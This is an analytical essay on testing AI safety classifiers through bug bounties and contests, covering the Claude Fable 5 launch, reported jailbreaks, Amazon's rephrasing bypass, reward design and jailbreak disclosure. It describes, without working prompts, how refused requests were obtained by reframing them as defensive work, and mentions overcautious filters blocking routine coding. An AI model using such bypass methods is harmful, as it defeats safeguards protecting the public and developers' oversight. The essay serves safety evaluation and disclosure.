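The 1.6% applies only to people like the testers, working under the same conditions. It doesn't apply to a later version of the same product, because the 2024 testers attacked a prototype that was too strict to sell. Real attackers may also have more time than the testers' two months. A criminal who expects to earn more than the prize has reason to continue after a tester would decide the prize no longer justifies the work. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic says it expects adversaries who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get round its safeguards.

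Differences in skill could raise or lower the rate. Anthropic picked its testers partly for their ability, so the average attacker is probably less skilled than the average tester. This is somewhat reassuring if each attacker has to start from scratch, but if attackers share what they find, the skill of the best attackers matters much more than the average.

Tools matter as well, since experts with automated attacks have beaten a filter that had withstood the paid participants in a bounty.

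Some differences favour the defender, since attackers don't get the guidance and feedback that testers do and may lose an account partway through. Nobody knows how large each effect is, so the 1.6% can't be reliably corrected.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5 before launch

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model after a clean bounty. Outsiders claimed almost immediately to have bypassed its filters, and the US government acted on one of the claims. The episode is the best test so far of how much a clean result shows about a filter's safety.

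Anthropic launched the same underlying model in two forms on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers in place. Those classifiers were very important because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

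SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises the results of the tests on the cybersecurity safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, but two that worked on particular tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to produce ransomware |
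| Trajectory Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| AISI, using the final version of Fable 5 | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, later extended to some multi-step actions, but no complete attack |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns | Succeeded 5.4% of the time, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |

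Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but several testers found narrower ones, so whether the test was clean depends on what one was looking for. In its launch post, Anthropic reported the bounty's clean result and acknowledged that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. It left out the bounty's two narrow jailbreaks and the Firefox exploit, which appeared in its *System Card* (2026), a technical report of more than 300 pages. The report's summary describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

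AISI's result shows why it matters who the testers are. In a few hours, its specialists developed a jailbreak for questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, which is arguably more than the public bounty achieved in 1,000 hours. AISI cautioned that the effort involved was not a measure of how Fable 5 compared with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. The automated attacker's 5.4% is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple and don't represent real cyberattacks.

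The same statistical method applies to the bounty's hours. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one implies, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI apparently paid its GPT-4 experts, that is about $33,000 of labour. The bounty is therefore good evidence against a universal jailbreak that a reasonably skilled person could find in a weekend, but weak evidence against one that a criminal group could afford to find.

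The same result sounds more reassuring when expressed in attempts, since no success in 100,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the success rate. Longer testing raises the lower bound on the average time to a jailbreak only in proportion to the hours spent. To show that a universal jailbreak takes at least 10,000 hours on average, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 hours without one. The success rate is also unlikely to be steady, since testers learn as they go and may do better later.

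In its launch post, Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model it has "made safe for general use". It also says that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and that the goal of the safeguards is to make them slow and costly enough for the company to detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The tests support the second claim much better than the first.

### The first claims of a bypass

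Shortly after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and published screenshots as evidence.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said the method persuaded the model to continue after refusing in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models, but did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. It added that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information anyone could find.

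The distinction between the model's refusals and the classifiers is reasonable, since at least one of Pliny's subjects, psychological manipulation, wasn't among those the new classifiers covered. It is also plausible that some answers came from another model, given how Fable 5 handed over flagged requests. But Anthropic was judging its own product. It also said a review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content, but outsiders can't check this without access to the records.

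Many people were not persuaded. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview and said that its guardrails against creating cyberattacks had been bypassed within days.

The bounty firm 0DIN claims that it ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on the first day and that eleven worked (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). Hall calls this a minimum because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before the firm had finished testing. Hall also reports that 130 jailbreaks had worked against Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 against Opus 4.8.

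This claim comes from a firm that sells a tool for running such tests. Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is, what counted as working, which subjects the eleven covered, or whether the answers came from Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Without those details, the figure neither confirms a serious failure nor contradicts Anthropic, which never claimed that narrow jailbreaks were impossible. Hall also attributes the government's action to Pliny's jailbreak, but Anthropic and the outside expert who read the evidence trace it to a different report.

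The downward trend is somewhat more believable than the count, because a firm that sells jailbreak testing has little reason to exaggerate a developer's progress. But the test uses a fixed catalogue of known techniques, so the trend may not hold for new attacks.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws after it had refused. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy shortly afterwards met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to restrict the model, and President Trump approved the decision.

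The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after the launch. It was an export control, a rule that limits which foreigners may access a technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

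On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic admitted the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

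### What the dispute was about

Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. It understood the government to believe that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. CyberScoop likewise reports that officials were worried about users reaching dangerous new capabilities.

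The model behind the filter was, by its maker's account, exceptionally good at attacking software. If rewording a request could get it to do something it had just refused to do, officials had reason to ask what else the same rewording might get it to do. They couldn't learn that from a bounty that had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours.

Anthropic replied that the technique gave access to no special capabilities. It tested other models on the same software and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company concluded that the technique had got past only the safety margin.

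Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She says in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then rephrased the request as ordinary defensive work, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing repairs to the code.

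She concluded that this "is not a guardrail bypass", because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence, and that export controls wouldn't reach foreign models that would soon be just as capable. Fortune (2026) summarises her view a little differently, reporting that she found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

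Moussouris is well qualified to judge, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Willison (2026) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* in which she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she has a settled view of the wider question. After the model returned, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but she acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their signatures add little evidence about the bypass.

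The two sides could agree on most of the facts. Fable 5 refused a request, then did much the same work when the researchers asked differently. That is a bypass in the plain sense of getting blocked content past a filter, and Anthropic later called it one. Moussouris argues that the filter should never have blocked the content.

The exploit code is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company's 12 June statement mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, while its 30 June post included the demonstration of an exploit. When Anthropic later published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block, it put exploit development under high-risk dual use, which it intends to block, rather than in the low-risk category that mostly makes up the safety margin. Anthropic can fairly answer that the exploit is no great danger because a small, older model can also write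 it, but that argument is about how much the attacker gained and doesn't show that the filter worked as designed.

The comparison with weaker models is also limited evidence, because weaker models would be expected to find the same flaws if Amazon's researchers used ones that were easy to find. It shows that nobody gained a dangerous capability in the reported test, but not what would have happened if someone had used the same technique to look for a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Testing that would require trying the technique on difficult, undiscovered flaws and comparing the results with those of the unfiltered model. Neither Anthropic's posts nor Moussouris's account describes such a test.

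Still, the known evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the finding was. The one independent reader thought it harmless, and Anthropic named the models on which it repeated the work, so others can check at least that part. Techzine, a trade publication, also considered the bypass minor at most and the government's response excessive, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Anthropic's later behaviour is also consistent with its account. According to the documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic will allow vulnerability discovery with that model, which is close to what its predecessor had refused to do for Amazon's researchers.

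The order is weak evidence that the filter had failed badly. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns had driven the order, according to CyberScoop. The decision to lift the controls doesn't prove the filter is safe either, since it came after Anthropic had changed the filter and spent two weeks in talks with officials.

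Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be using, arguing that no leading developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. That is probably true, since testers find narrow jailbreaks so readily. But Fable 5 had more at stake than most products because the model behind its filter was stronger, so a government could reasonably ask for more assurance before its release, though not for a test showing that no bypass exists.

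### Which claims a clean test can support

A clean test can put a lower limit on the effort an attack takes. To be useful, the claim has to include the testers' skills, tools and hours, and what would have counted as success. A government or a rival can compare "People of this kind, with these tools, would need at least 330 hours on average" with the resources of the attackers it fears, but "No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" is too vague for that. Feffer and colleagues similarly ask that every report state, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the test met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations it carried out.

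A clean test can also show that there is probably no easy universal jailbreak among the kinds of attack that the testers tried. Fable 5's bounty result has held up in this respect. Anthropic said on 30 June that it knew of no universal jailbreak of the model, and FAR.AI found none in July. Several groups using different methods reached the same result, which is more convincing than a single bounty, although FAR.AI tested the filter after Anthropic had strengthened it. The claim covers only universal jailbreaks, so the narrow bypasses of June don't refute it.

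A clean test cannot show that a filter has no bypass, or that a better-equipped attacker would also fail. The result also does not carry over to another subject, a later version of the filter or a stronger model behind the filter. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks provides little evidence about narrow ones, and a narrow jailbreak can do serious harm if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous enough.

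More testing can't show whether the sponsor has drawn the line in the right place. Anthropic published its detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block only after the controls had ended. Publishing that list by 9 June, with a rule for judging how serious a breach was, would at least have given Anthropic, Amazon and the government a common standard for judging Amazon's report, which another thousand hours of clean testing before the launch would not have done.

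## Which rewards bring in useful findings

If a bounty's reward is too small to keep good testers working, the fact that nobody found a serious flaw is weak evidence that there are none. Most research on how testers respond to rewards is about ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that lets a stranger read someone's messages, and only some of it applies to moderation classifiers.

### A tester's expected pay

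Someone deciding whether to enter a bounty can estimate what an hour's work is worth:

expected pay per hour = reward × chance of success × chance of being first ÷ hours worked

In a hypothetical example, a sponsor offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and a tester who works on it for 60 hours has a 2% chance of finding one. If the sponsor pays everyone who succeeds, the tester's expected pay is $25,000 × 0.02 ÷ 60, or about $8 an hour. Another sponsor offers ten partial prizes of $1,000. If the same 60 hours give the tester a 20% chance at each, the expected pay is about $33 an hour. The partial prizes are also less risky. If the ten are independent, the tester has about an 89% chance of winning at least one, compared with a 2% chance of winning the prize for a universal jailbreak.

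Some sponsors pay only the first person to succeed, as OpenAI did with the main prize in its GPT-5.5 bounty. If 100 testers like this one compete for a single $25,000 prize, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will win it. The sponsor can expect to pay about $21,700 for 6,000 hours of work, or $3.60 an hour. A tester who knew how many others had entered might reasonably decide not to enter.

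Large prizes suit experts better. Someone with a 40% chance of finding the universal jailbreak could expect to earn an average of $167 an hour, as much as the other scheme would pay a tester who won all ten partial prizes. But a single large prize encourages testers to search for a long time and in secret, because sharing a promising idea might help a rival win, and the sponsor may never hear of weaknesses that fall short of the prize. Partial prizes bring in information earlier and give less skilled testers a reason to take part. But they also encourage testers to split one weakness into several reports and to stop working on each report as soon as it qualifies.

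### What happened when Google paid more

The best evidence on how testers respond to money comes from Google's main bounty for security flaws, which Wang, Banchio and colleagues studied in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). The bounty's rewards had hardly changed since 2013. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged.

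The team, all affiliated with Google Research, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The data covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. For comparison, the team used two other Google bounties whose rewards had stayed the same.

Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the change, a rise of 37%, but the team found no definitive evidence that the higher rewards had caused it. The effect on valuable findings was clearer:

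| | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws of high or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 4.67 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

Elasticity here is the percentage change in the number of findings divided by the percentage change in the average payment. Severe flaws rose by 55% while payments rose by 230%, an elasticity of 0.24. For Tier 0 flaws the elasticity was 7.24, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44, so the exact figure is of little use. Google received three more Tier 0 flaws a month, and the jump in July 2024 is the study's strongest evidence that the higher payments had an effect. The comparison bounties showed no significant change.

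The table also gives a rough cost for the extra findings. Google's monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, and it received about 5.5 more of them a month. That is roughly $17,000 for each additional flaw, more than twice the new average payment, because Google also paid the higher rate for flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. The extra spending may still be good value if an attacker could have done serious damage with one of the additional flaws.

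With the higher rewards, experienced participants found more of the valuable flaws and a small group of newcomers was unusually productive, but the number of newcomers did not increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional researchers go where the pay is good, while incidental researchers report what they happen to notice and hardly respond to a bigger reward. An earlier study of HackerOne programmes by Sridhar and Ng found that bounty size had little effect on the supply of reports. The two studies are compatible, since the effect at Google was concentrated among the most valuable findings.

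Some of Google's gain may have come from professionals moving from other bounty programs, since the team knew of no other large program that raised its rewards in the same period. If every company had tripled its rewards, each would probably have gained less. The data also end before AI tools for finding flaws became common in 2025.

### Why filters are harder to price

Google's experience suggests that sponsors should pay far more for the hardest findings than for easy ones. This probably holds for filters too, since the few people who can find a universal jailbreak can choose where to work. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a finding.

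Google treats two reports as duplicates if they trace back to the same underlying problem, but a jailbreak rarely has an identifiable cause. Two testers might submit role-plays with different characters and wording, and the sponsor may be unable to tell whether they exploit the same weakness. If the sponsor pays for both, testers have a reason to submit many variants, but if it pays only for the first, someone with a new technique may get nothing because the result looks familiar. Whether a report counts as the first then depends partly on the sponsor's judgement, which the tester can't predict.

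A jailbreak's success is also a matter of degree. The model might give half of the forbidden details, or all of them on one attempt in three, whereas a working demonstration usually settles whether an ordinary software flaw exists. Testers have little reason to go beyond whatever pass mark the sponsor sets, as happened in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. A reward that rose with the amount of detail would encourage them to continue, but it would also reward padding, which had already fooled Anthropic's grader.

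OpenAI has largely avoided these difficulties by keeping general jailbreaks out of its public bounties. One of its reasons when it opened its security bounty in 2023 was that investigating problems with a model's behaviour requires a great deal of research by specialists, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

### The flood of reports

Rewards also attract people who haven't found anything. The best-known example is curl, a free program for transferring data. In 2025 its bounty attracted large numbers of AI-written reports, many describing flaws that didn't exist. In the first weeks of 2026 the project received 20 reports, seven of them within 16 hours, and none described a real vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Linux.org.ru reports in *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после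 месячного перерыва* (2026) that the share of reports the project could confirm had fallen from over 15% to under 5%.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in January that it would stop paying for reports, mainly to remove the incentive to send in junk. Reports kept arriving, but their quality soon improved. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he says that good reports, nearly all written with the help of AI, have replaced the worthless ones. He credits better tools and says that maintainers of many other projects have seen the same change. Ending the bounty was therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement.

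The problem was now the number of reports. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In July, the project refused all vulnerability reports so that its small security team could rest. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimates that each report takes hours to days of work and notes that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Many reports are also duplicates, because people who run the same tools find the same flaws.

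Ending payment did not make people more modest about their findings either. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions over the last few years as less than high severity, and that researchers almost never understate a problem.

The curl project's experience suggests that once AI makes flaws easy to find, the people who check them run short of time. A filter bounty could easily have the same problem, since anyone can have a language model write thousands of prompts. Unlike curl, though, the bounty's operator can have testers attack a copy of the system on its own servers. It can then look up what the model really answered, run the prompt again and have a grader score the result, so rejecting an invented jailbreak should take very little time. A person still has to decide whether a real one is new or serious.

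### Deposits, limits and reputation

Bounty platforms, which handle reports on behalf of many companies, have tried to keep out junk by making it costlier to take part. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, list several of their rules, along with some that individual programmes have adopted:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the researcher's deposit if a report is spam and returns it if the report was wrong but honest |
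| Submission limit | Immunefi allows newcomers one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment |
| Reputation score | The Node.js programme on HackerOne turns away newcomers who have no record of valid reports |
| Payment threshold | Sherlock withholds payment until a researcher has enough valid reports |
| Proof | GitHub demands a working demonstration of each flaw |
| Ban | Bugcrowd permanently bans people who send in low-effort reports en masse |

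All of these measures burden honest testers too. A limit of one report a day hardly matters to someone who spends weeks on a universal jailbreak, though it would matter in a scheme that pays for many small findings. A deposit is harder on people with little money. Demands for proof can also go too far. When the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, it got no bounty because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. A filter bounty has a similar problem if testers must prove a bypass by making the model write out something dangerous.

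Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether such rules benefit the company that runs the bounty. In their model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. The rules add a cost that only the researchers bear, since attackers never submit reports. Researchers join until the expected gain of the last one to enter just covers that cost, so stricter rules mean fewer researchers. The company sets its bounty in advance and leaves it there. Its triage work grows in proportion to the researchers' total effort, and its cost is

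cost = damage from flaws that attackers find first + bounties paid + β × researchers' total effort

where β is the triage burden that each unit of effort creates.

In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. Attackers then face less competition and do more damage, but the company pays fewer bounties and has less to read. These are the resulting costs, in the model's own units:

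| Triage burden (β) | Cost under lenient rules | Cost under strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

Strict rules benefit a company only when β exceeds about 0.21. The exact figure applies only to the model, but all 14 sets of numbers the team tried had a break-even point. Strict rules hurt companies more when they had more to lose from an attack. With no triage burden, raising the damage per exploited flaw from 30 to 100 raised the loss from 1.18 to 11.01. In the main example, a company that adjusted its bounty after the rules changed never gained from strict rules, because it could already discourage researchers by paying less.

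Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the model contains no worthless reports, so it omits the main benefit of anti-spam rules. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws, which other studies partly contradict. The model therefore can't show that the rules do more harm than good, but it does show a drawback that a platform could easily miss. As experts leave, each one who remains wins more often (2.3% of the time instead of 1.7%), so the platform's figures for the average researcher improve while the company's protection gets worse.

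The team also offers a test that a company could apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if the money it saved on triage and bounties exceeds the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the number of valid serious reports lost. Suppose that a rule saves $50,000 and the company receives two fewer serious reports. The rule passes if an attack would cost less than $25,000. A rule for testing a forum's spam filter might well pass, but a rule for testing a filter that guards against help with biological weapons almost certainly wouldn't. Failing the test doesn't prove that a rule did harm. Strict entry rules in biology are also meant to keep dangerous answers away from people who might use them, a purpose that the team's model leaves out.

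### Standing bounties, timed campaigns and contests

A standing bounty suits a filter that changes often, because testers can report a new weakness whenever they notice one. But it gives them no particular reason to look now rather than later. A timed campaign concentrates effort on one version of a system and lets the sponsor plan its triage staff around a closing date, but testers have no reason to keep looking after that date.

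OpenAI combined the two when it raised its rewards for security flaws in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and that short campaigns on newly launched features will have their own bonus money. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature, by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and by a further factor for loyalty. The top payment of $171,925 on a base of $100,000 implies a maximum loyalty factor of 1.15.

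The advertised increases assume that a tester gets every bonus. In OpenAI's example, reported in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure is the maximum base of $30,000 with all three bonuses at their highest. A newcomer who sent in an excellent report of the same flaw in an older feature would get $34,500, if newcomers receive no loyalty bonus.

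The design is sensible given the evidence from Google and curl. The quality bonus rewards reports that are quicker to check, and the loyalty bonus favours experienced researchers, who found many of Google's most valuable flaws. OpenAI also promised to top up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, which should make researchers less likely to hold back findings when they expect bounties to rise.

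However, these rewards are mainly for conventional security flaws, and they may draw testers away from filters. Quinn, a journalist at the technology site Digit, reports that OpenAI's safety bounty launched in March with a top reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws. Professionals who can do both kinds of work have a good reason to choose security, unless they have a realistic chance at OpenAI's $50,000 biology prize.

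Public contests attract many more people, but most entrants find the same easy things. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges and 72 solved them all. The easiest challenge had 213 solutions and the hardest had 74. Of the 93 active entrants who solved fewer than ten challenges, only one solved the hardest. The contest used invented scenarios, mostly about extracting secret data, so its success rates are weak evidence about real moderation classifiers. A sponsor could still use such a contest to find skilled testers and invite them to a private bounty.

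In October 2026 Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm that tests models for AI developers, relaunched its Arena, a public site for red-teaming contests, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the firm would release new challenges each week until 2 November and that top performers can earn invitations to paid testing work. The contest covers hidden instructions that hijack AI agents and does not cover moderation filters. Gray Swan also runs private arenas in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

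Weekly releases probably help keep people interested, since latecomers can still compete to be first at a new challenge. Gray Swan is concerned about losing their interest. In the firm's first contest, in September 2024, even the best-defended models usually failed within about a day, and the most successful entrant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, told Kahn that the work now takes much more technical skill and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, but he says it would be shrinking if the firm hadn't worked to keep them engaged.

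If a better filter halves a tester's chance of success and doubles the hours needed, the reward has to quadruple to keep the expected hourly pay the same. A sponsor that improves its filter without raising the reward will therefore get less effort from testers each year, and could mistake the drop in reports for a sign that the filter is safe.

### Other motives and the costs of the work

People also test filters for reasons other than money. They took part in Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 even though it offered no prize for the first two days. Reports to curl continued after the payments stopped. Some testers want credit or a reputation that leads to paid work, and the Arena's training certificates are meant to help with that. Others want to publish, or to try a model they couldn't otherwise use. Quick feedback also matters, because a tester who waits weeks for a verdict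 may lose interest.

Free access attracts people who want only the access, as Anthropic suspected of some of its testers. Strict confidentiality denies testers most of the credit, so a sponsor that imposes it probably has to pay more to attract the same people. Unsuccessful testers do badly under it, because they get no money and can't show anyone what they did.

Testers bear most of the financial risk in a bounty. Anthropic's public demonstration paid about $15 per estimated hour of play, but four of the 339 participants received all the money. The 183 active testers in Anthropic's 2024 bounty earned an average of about $520 for about 26 hours each, but the average doesn't show how many earned nothing. Hourly pay moves this risk to the sponsor. It also suits work in which finding nothing is a useful result, such as checking whether an old bypass still works, because a bounty would pay nothing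 for that result.

OpenAI has acknowledged that eliciting vile material for a living can distress people. A bounty may make this worse, because testers who have had enough still lose money by stopping. Testers in a biology bounty mostly read technical text, whereas testing a filter for hate speech or sexual violence means reading or writing such material for hours, perhaps about a group to which the tester belongs. People with personal experience of these subjects are also the most useful testers for them. For this kind of work, an hourly wage with the right to stop or change subjects is fairer than a prize. It probably also produces more honest results, since testers have no reason to continue when they are too upset to judge what they are reading.

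## How a finding is rated, reported and shared

A tester who finds a bypass, whether for a wage, for a prize or out of curiosity, has to report it to somebody who can act on it. That person has to triage it and decide who else should know. Software companies long ago developed a routine for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes only after an agreed time or a fix. AI developers have borrowed the idea, but it is less suited to moderation classifiers than to ordinary software.

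### Coordinated disclosure for software

In the simplest case, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the company that makes the program. The company reproduces the flaw, rates its severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and writes a patch. Meanwhile, the researcher says nothing publicly during an embargo that traditionally lasts a few months. Then both publish, and the flaw gets an identifier on a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can call it by the same name.

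When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can tell them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It receives reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Under this system, no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

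The embargo works because it can end once there is a patch, and anyone who installs the patch is safe from the published method. But a bypass may have no complete fix, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. An embargo that lasts until the technique stops working altogether may therefore never end, while one that ends after 90 days may give attackers a method that still works some of the time.

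A bypass may also work on other companies' systems, and it is hard to know which. Engineers can often list the software products that contain a faulty component, but somebody has to try a bypass on each filter to see whether it works, and that may break each company's terms of service.

### Finding somewhere to send a report

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They write partly from their own frustrating experience of reporting jailbreaks. They say that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme.

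Google says that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs people to the feedback tools in its products. The two researchers tried them. One is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, but users get no acknowledgement and can't track their report. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, with a notice that Google may take no action. Neither has room to describe a method, so Google would learn about one bad answer but not the technique that produced it.

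SpaceXAI asks for reports by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, but it is a bad sign if a report about chemical weapons gets only an automated reply.

Established organisations do somewhat better. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release and knows people inside the companies. Even so, Gleave says that developers dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act.

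Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from answering reports. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, which a victim could later use to show negligence. This is plausible, but they have no example of a company that ignored a report for this reason, and a company with too few staff to handle reports would also leave them unanswered.

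### Reproducing a bypass that works only sometimes

Once a report arrives, the developer has to reproduce the bypass. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Kumari notes in *Explained* that a prompt that fails once may work when repeated. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, a triager who tries it five times has about a 17% chance of seeing only failures, and might reject a genuine finding. Nine attempts bring that chance below 5%. For a jailbreak that works 1% of the time, the triager would need about 300 attempts to get below 5%, which an attacker could easily make with a script.

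The filter may also have changed since the tester used it. Chance matters less on a social platform, but a platform can change its threshold overnight. A useful report therefore has to include the date, the product version, and the number of attempts and successes. It also has to identify which model answered if the product, like Fable 5, passes some requests to a weaker one.

Few testers will think of all this without a form that lists it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, along with disclosure programmes, run by developers, that cover flaws in a model's behaviour, and a coordination centre to pass each report to every company it might concern. Myers wrote in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team was building a prototype website for the reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners.

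A version of the website, called FLARE-AI, appeared in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as an open-source system through which anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The tester fills in one form, which the system is meant to send to everybody who needs to see it. One destination is the online platform that CERT/CC uses for software flaws. Specialists there review the report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the developers and other affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE identifier.

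This is the closest thing yet to the coordination centre proposed in 2025, but it is at an early stage. Zhu and colleagues say that only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports. CVE identifiers may also suit bypasses poorly, because each is meant for a distinct flaw and a jailbreak often isn't one.

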